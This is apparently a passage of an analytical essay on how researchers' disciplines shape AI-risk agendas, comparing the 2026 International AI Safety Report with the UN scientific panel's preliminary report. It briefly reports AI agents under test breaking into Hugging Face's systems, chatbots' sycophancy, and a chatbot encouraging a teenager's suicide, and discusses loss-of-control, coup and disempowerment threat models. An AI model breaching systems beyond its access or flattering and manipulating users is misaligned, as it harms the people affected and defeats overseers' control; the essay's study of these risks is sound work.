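The early essays by Christiano and Critch suggest that people in AI safety could identify gradual disempowerment without outside help. Computer scientists already knew the game theory needed to study multi-agent risks. Davidson needed political science to explain coups, but could learn it by reading. On this evidence, a field with a narrow mix of disciplines can still think of a danger if its members read widely.

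But six years passed between Christiano's essay and *Gradual Disempowerment*, and an early mention of a danger gives others much less to test than a detailed account does. The borrowed concepts supplied much of that detail. They explain why a government might stop listening to citizens it doesn't tax, and why a small part of an army can be enough to seize power. Without them, people could still have worried about humans losing influence or power becoming concentrated, but they would have had less idea what to measure or prevent.

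Dafoe's career also counts in favour of recruiting from other fields. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2015 paper of Dafoe's on how economic and military competition limits what societies can choose. Hammond and colleagues cite the 2020 paper on cooperation, and Critch credits Dafoe with bringing in both tight coupling and "structural risk", danger that arises from a situation rather than from any one actor's misuse or mistake. One political scientist therefore contributed to the background of three of these four threat models. But Dafoe was writing about competition before joining FHI, so FHI may have hired someone who already had the interests it wanted.

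Of the four threat models, the one whose main advocate came from a neighbouring engineering discipline seems to have had the most trouble being accepted. This would fit the idea that institutions listen more readily to colleagues who have read about another field than to people trained in it. But four examples are far too few to establish this, and the difference in what the advocates feared could explain the resistance equally well.

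### Dangers that nobody has named

A more serious weakness of these histories is that they include only threat models that somebody eventually proposed and others noticed. A danger that nobody has recognized leaves no paper to trace, and an outsider's warning that nobody cited is almost as hard to find. The field may therefore look better at correcting itself than it is. Credit also tends to go to whoever put an idea in the field's own language. For example, readers usually cite Christiano for the concerns in the essay, although Christiano wrote that they were not novel.

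Wei Dai raised a related concern in the comments on Christiano's essay, that a vivid story about one AI risk can stick in readers' minds until they think it is the main or only danger. Dai listed other possibilities, including AI-driven persuasion that leaves everyone effectively insane. Adding a newly discovered threat to a list can make the list look complete, just as Fischhoff's diagram looked complete to the mechanics who overlooked its missing branches.

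Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them, then catching a second group and counting how many are marked. In principle, the same method could estimate how many dangers remain unidentified. Suppose machine learning researchers list 40 dangers, sociologists list 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Two-thirds of the sociologists' dangers are also on the machine learning list, which suggests that the machine learning researchers named two-thirds of all dangers. Their 40 dangers would then be two-thirds of a total of 60. The two groups named 50 different dangers between them, so about 10 would remain unidentified.

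This assumes that each danger is equally easy to think of and that the groups compile their lists independently, and neither is likely. If both groups have read the same famous books, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low. Worse, suppose that another 40 dangers require knowledge that nobody in either group has, such as veterinary medicine or maritime insurance. The lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 60, although the true total would be 100. The method can reveal dangers that one group happened to miss, but not those that neither group had the knowledge to think of.

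Researchers could get a better idea of how much is missing by asking a third group as unlike the first two as possible, such as veterinarians. It would be somewhat reassuring if the veterinarians named mostly dangers already on the lists, but many credible new ones would show that the earlier estimate was too low. Researchers could also collect AI incidents and check whether anyone had described that kind of failure beforehand, and in which discipline. This check wouldn't depend on any panel's opinion, but it would cover only dangers that have already done some harm, which leaves out the extinction scenarios that much of the field exists to prevent.

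## Two international AI assessments with the same chair

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helped to lead two international groups that reported to the world's governments on AI's dangers in 2026. In February Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second in a series. In July the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report*. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The two reports differ a good deal in what they cover, which suggests that the training of the person in charge does not by itself determine what a group studies. Ressa's influence is only one possible reason for the difference.

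### Who appointed the two groups

The Safety Report began with a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues write that 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The advisers commented on the report, but the writers had full discretion over its content. The UK's AI Security Institute supplied nine of the 14 secretariat staff.

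The report covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects partly so that the report would complement the UN panel's work.

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, an open call brought in more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and of men and women, with no more than two members of any nationality. The members then elected Bengio and Ressa. The panel must report every year on AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts" outside the military.

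Governments argued about how much control they should have over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted more say in choosing the experts, and richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The panel also works much faster than the IPCC and wrote its first report in about three months.

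### The members' fields

The rough count by field below is based on the short biography of each member on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page. Each person is counted once, under the field in which the biography says they trained or formerly practised. If it doesn't say, the count uses the field of their professorship, or the field of their current work if they have no professorship listed. Computing includes AI, machine learning, data science and the study of how people interact with computers. It also includes people with a joint post in computing and another field, and people whose biographies describe them only as AI scientists or experts.

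| Field | Members | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 32 | Bengio and 31 others |
| Physics | 2 | Melahat Bilge Demirköz, Román Orús |
| Medicine | 1 | Bilal Mateen |
| Economics | 1 | Leslie Teo |
| Philosophy | 1 | Mark Coeckelbergh |
| Children's rights and digital media | 1 | Sonia Livingstone |
| Journalism | 1 | Maria Ressa |
| AI governance | 1 | Andrei Neznamov |

Computing therefore accounts for 80% of the panel, though other reasonable ways of classifying members change this somewhat. Martha Palmer also works in linguistics and Aleksandra Korolova in public affairs, while the biographies of Awa Bousso Dramé and Haitao Song don't include what either studied. Moving all four out of computing lowers the share to 70%. Counting Mateen and Teo by their current jobs, which are in AI, raises it from 80% to 85%.

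The UN nevertheless describes the panel as multidisciplinary, listing its disciplines as core technical AI, applied AI, safety and infrastructure, and AI policy, ethics and impact. A computer scientist could belong to any of these, and many of those on the panel do work on policy, ethics and impact. The biographies of at least ten of the 32 mention responsible AI, effects on society, democratic governance or human–computer interaction.

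The Safety Report lists its 34 writers (including Bengio) by employer and not by field, so a matching count isn't possible from the report alone. Of the 34, 19 work at universities or public research institutes, 12 at independent research groups and think tanks, and one at a British government research agency. The other two are independent. None of the 34 lists a large AI company as an employer, while four UN panel members work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce.

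Employers are a poor guide to training, as the backgrounds of the writers mentioned earlier in connection with newer threat models show. David Duvenaud works on machine learning, as Bengio does, but Atoosa Kasirzadeh is a philosopher, and Tom Davidson studied physics and philosophy. Four people are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole team. Counting only the writers would also miss advice from the report's informal reviewers, including the economist Anton Korinek, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Roel Dobbe, who applied system safety to AI.

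### What each report covers

The Safety Report's chapter on risks has eight headings:

- AI-generated content and criminal activity
- Influence and manipulation
- Cyberattacks
- Biological and chemical risks
- Reliability challenges
- Loss of control
- Labour market impacts
- Risks to human autonomy

The UN report sorts its findings into seven domains, which mix risks with benefits:

- Artificial intelligence science, advances and trajectories
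- Societal applications: science, health, education and agriculture
- Economic implications
- Security, systems and environmental implications
- Human rights, information and democracy
- Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- Management, governance and reliability

The table compares how much space each assessment gives to six subjects. The Safety Report's figures come from the page numbers in its table of contents. The UN figures are rougher because subjects such as loss of control come up under several headings. They cover the 31 pages of findings and leave out the summary, introduction and closing sections.

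| Subject | Safety Report (51 pages on risks) | UN report (31 pages of findings) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 8 pages | About 1 page |
| Misuse for crime, cyberattacks and weapons | 19 pages | About 2 pages, nearly all on cyberattacks |
| Information integrity | 7 pages | About 5 pages, some of them on wider human rights |
| Child safety | No heading | About 1 page |
| Labour | 5 pages | Under 1 page |
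| Environment | No heading | One paragraph |

Loss of control takes up 16% of the Safety Report's pages on risks and about 3% of the UN findings. The gap would still be large if either count were wrong by a factor of two. It exists partly because the UN findings also cover benefits and the general state of AI, which leaves a smaller share for each risk.

The UN panel gives loss of control less space but still treats it as a serious concern. In the summary of its report, the panel warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. In the panel's press release of 1 July 2026, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa, a journalist, spoke in the same release of risks "to societies, to security, and to our species", so her stated concerns extend beyond the media.

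The reports also agree about labour, despite their difference in length, and both groups seem to have read similar studies. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, summarises the Safety Report as finding no significant effect on overall employment so far but possible harm to junior workers. The UN panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in the employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, as well as Danish data showing almost no effect.

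Although 32 of the panel's 40 members were computer scientists, it gave a great deal of space to human rights, inequality between countries, and neglected languages, rather than writing mostly about technical dangers. This counts against the strong claim that disciplines determine an agenda. The weaker claim that they influence it could still be true, because the other eight members may have had more influence than their number suggests.

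### The specialist in children's rights

Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, is an expert on children's rights in digital settings. The UN report names child safety in one of its seven domain headings, while the Safety Report has no heading for it. Livingstone may have put children on the agenda, but the headings alone don't show that she did.

The contents of that domain weaken the inference, because child safety is a smaller part of it than the heading suggests. Of its nine key points, five are about languages and cultural inclusion, three are about companion chatbots and mental health, and only one is mainly about children. The report says more about children elsewhere, including in a section on human rights and in an account of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it.

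A subject can have a heading without having a specialist. Agriculture and the environment also appear in domain headings, but no biography describes an agricultural or environmental scientist. The closest is Dramé's, which mentions a company called CoastGIS. The Safety Report has no heading for children, but it addresses harm to them by covering AI-generated child sexual abuse material under criminal content.

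The mandates explain much of the difference between the reports. The Safety Report left the broader social questions to other assessments before the UN panel had any members. It came out on 3 February, and Euronews (2026) reported the General Assembly's vote on the 40 names ten days later. Bengio and colleagues therefore can't have narrowed their scope in response to the appointment of Livingstone or any other panel member.

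The change between the two editions of the Safety Report also suggests that scope can determine which risks an assessment covers. Bengio chaired both editions, but privacy, bias, copyright and the environment were subjects of the report in 2025 and outside its focus in 2026. The writers give the change of scope as the reason, but the writing team may have changed too, so scope may not be the only cause.

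The audiences differ as well. According to Euronews, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would help all member states take part "regardless of their technological capacity". Many member states will never build an advanced model, but their children already use chatbots. The UN panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. That figure would be relevant to its readers whoever served on the panel.

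There is some evidence on Livingstone's side, however. The panel's FAQ lists possible subjects, including human rights and the cultural and linguistic implications of AI, but does not mention children. The panel's broad mandate allowed it to write about child safety but did not require it to. Its treatment of the subject also resembles the work of a children's rights scholar. The Safety Report places abuse images among criminal uses of AI, whereas the UN panel discusses them as violations of a child's right to protection. The panel also considers AI toys and child development, and recommends child rights impact assessments.

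Even this could have come from someone else. Nine UN staff served as rapporteurs for the report, including two from the UN's human rights office and three from UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture. They don't control the content, but they know the language of rights well. And if the Secretary-General chose Livingstone because the UN already cared about children online, then her appointment was partly a result of the agenda. Drafts marked with their authors' names would help settle this, as would an outline from before the members met, if one exists.

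Livingstone's presence probably affected how the panel wrote about children more than whether it did so.

### Members' own research

The report's coverage of language is a better place to look for the members' influence, since its references show whose work the panel used. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a 2026 paper co-written by Anna Korhonen, one of its members, for the claim that AI serves only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages. It also cites a paper on African languages whose first author is another member, Tuka Alhanai. A full-page box on why language models produce fluent text more easily than true text adapts an article that a third member, Bernhard Schölkopf, wrote with Léon Bottou.

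People seem to have brought subjects with them, as the recruitment explanation predicts. With only three months to write, they had good reason to start from research they knew. But Korhonen, Alhanai and Schölkopf all count as computing in the table, so these passages could have been predicted from their specialisms but not from a count by discipline. The linguistic inequality of AI also falls within the panel's suggested remit, and a fair review by other people might have cited the same papers.

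The Safety Report is an opposite case. Its writing team included Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote about AI-enabled coups, and Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Yet none of the report's eight risk headings is about concentration of power or about people slowly losing their influence over society. The heading on human autonomy mainly covers fading skills, overreliance and companion chatbots, according to Inside Privacy's summary. An Indian minister's foreword mentions concentration of power, so the subject may well come up under other headings.

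The UN panel included none of these four writers, but it devoted a section of about two pages to the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries. The dangers listed there include political power without accountability and the loss of tax revenue if income shifts from labour to capital. Evidently, a group can include the people who developed a threat model without giving it a heading, and a group without them can take up a similar danger. The panel may be interested in who controls AI because it answers to nearly every country in the world, and most of them control very little of the technology.

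### Gaps, limits and an incident

The UN panel names seven areas in which the evidence does not yet allow confident conclusions:

- Productivity across whole economies
- Effects on the labour market
- Chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors
- The environment
- The global AI supply chain
- How well governance instruments work
- AI's effects on individuals and society

Several of the subjects that get few pages are on this list. The panel says that nobody has standardised how to measure AI's environmental effects over its whole life cycle. An environmental scientist might have found more to say, but could not have supplied measurements that companies had not made.

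The UN panel's mandate partly explains why it says so little about biological weapons. The General Assembly restricted the panel to the non-military domain, which the panel took to exclude chemical and biological misuse insofar as it concerns the military. Misuse by terrorists and other non-state actors remains within its remit. On that risk, the panel says that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents but that the extent of the danger is poorly understood. The Safety Report also describes substantial uncertainty, yet it gives biological and chemical risks seven pages, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain the UN panel's brevity. The panel's shorter format and broader mandate are likely reasons, and the absence of a biologist or weapons specialist could be another.

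The panel soon changed the balance. In July it said it planned short briefs on pressing issues, such as the environment, child safety and governance instruments. The first brief was about loss of control. The panel announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) and published it on 21 September, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

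Within 12 weeks, the same 40 people went from about one page on the subject to a whole brief. Bengio has long worried about loss of control and may have pressed for the brief, but he was already co-chair in July. The change was that the group now had a real incident to analyse. This is the clearest case in either assessment of a group's attention shifting without a change in its members' disciplines.

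### A definition without makers

Eryk Salvaggio researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge. His *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) argues that the panel defines AI in a way that hides the people who make it, which a count of pages can't detect.

Salvaggio compares four official definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and are "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The European Union's AI Act restored the word "designed" in 2024, but not "human-defined". The UN panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither design nor objectives.

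Salvaggio argues that the wording matters because it affects whom governments hold responsible. The panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning exaggerated agreement with their users. Salvaggio replies that companies trained the models in a way that strengthened this tendency and then chose to release them. These are different threat models of the same harm, so a government that accepts the panel's wording may look for ways to restrain a machine, while one that accepts Salvaggio's may look at how a company earns money from keeping people in conversation.

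The criticism is fair about the definition, which leaves out the makers of AI, but too hard on the rest of the report. Salvaggio acknowledges one passage that blames design and deployment decisions, and there are others. The panel calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" and says private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

The evidence that this is a disciplinary blind spot is mixed. Computer scientists talk every day about systems that learn, and it was someone from the humanities who noticed what that way of speaking leaves out, which fits the idea quite well. But Salvaggio mostly blames Bengio's concern with existential risk and the panel's wish to look neutral. The OECD had also removed the human-defined objectives more than two years before the panel first met, so the panel's membership can't have started the trend. And the panel already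 included a philosopher of technology and a journalist who had investigated the power of technology companies, but their presence did not prevent the definition. They may have objected to it and lost, or they may have thought it good enough, since no member had to endorse every point.

### Members and funders

The other main criticism is about money. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), published in the British newspaper *Byline Times*, reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. According to the headline, the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, but this is not an admission that they changed the findings.

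The panel's stated safeguard is disclosure: according to its FAQ, members serve in a personal capacity and must declare any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The FAQ does not mention publishing these declarations or excluding anyone from a discussion. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* makes a similar complaint about the panel's funders, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The panel names them, but that does not show how it limits their influence.

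This kind of influence would be hard to see in the text. For instance, the report's short history of open AI models mentions Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat, and each of these companies employs a panel member. But the history also mentions models from companies that don't, and it could hardly leave out Llama. Elsewhere, the panel criticizes the companies for largely designing their own safety tests and deciding which results governments see.

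Neither complaint about money concerns disciplines, and recruiting from more fields would not remove a conflict of interest. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, the views of scientists with and without industry funding differed about as much as the views of scientists from different disciplines. Nobody has compared funding with discipline in this way for the UN panel, and doing so would be difficult with only eight members from outside computing.
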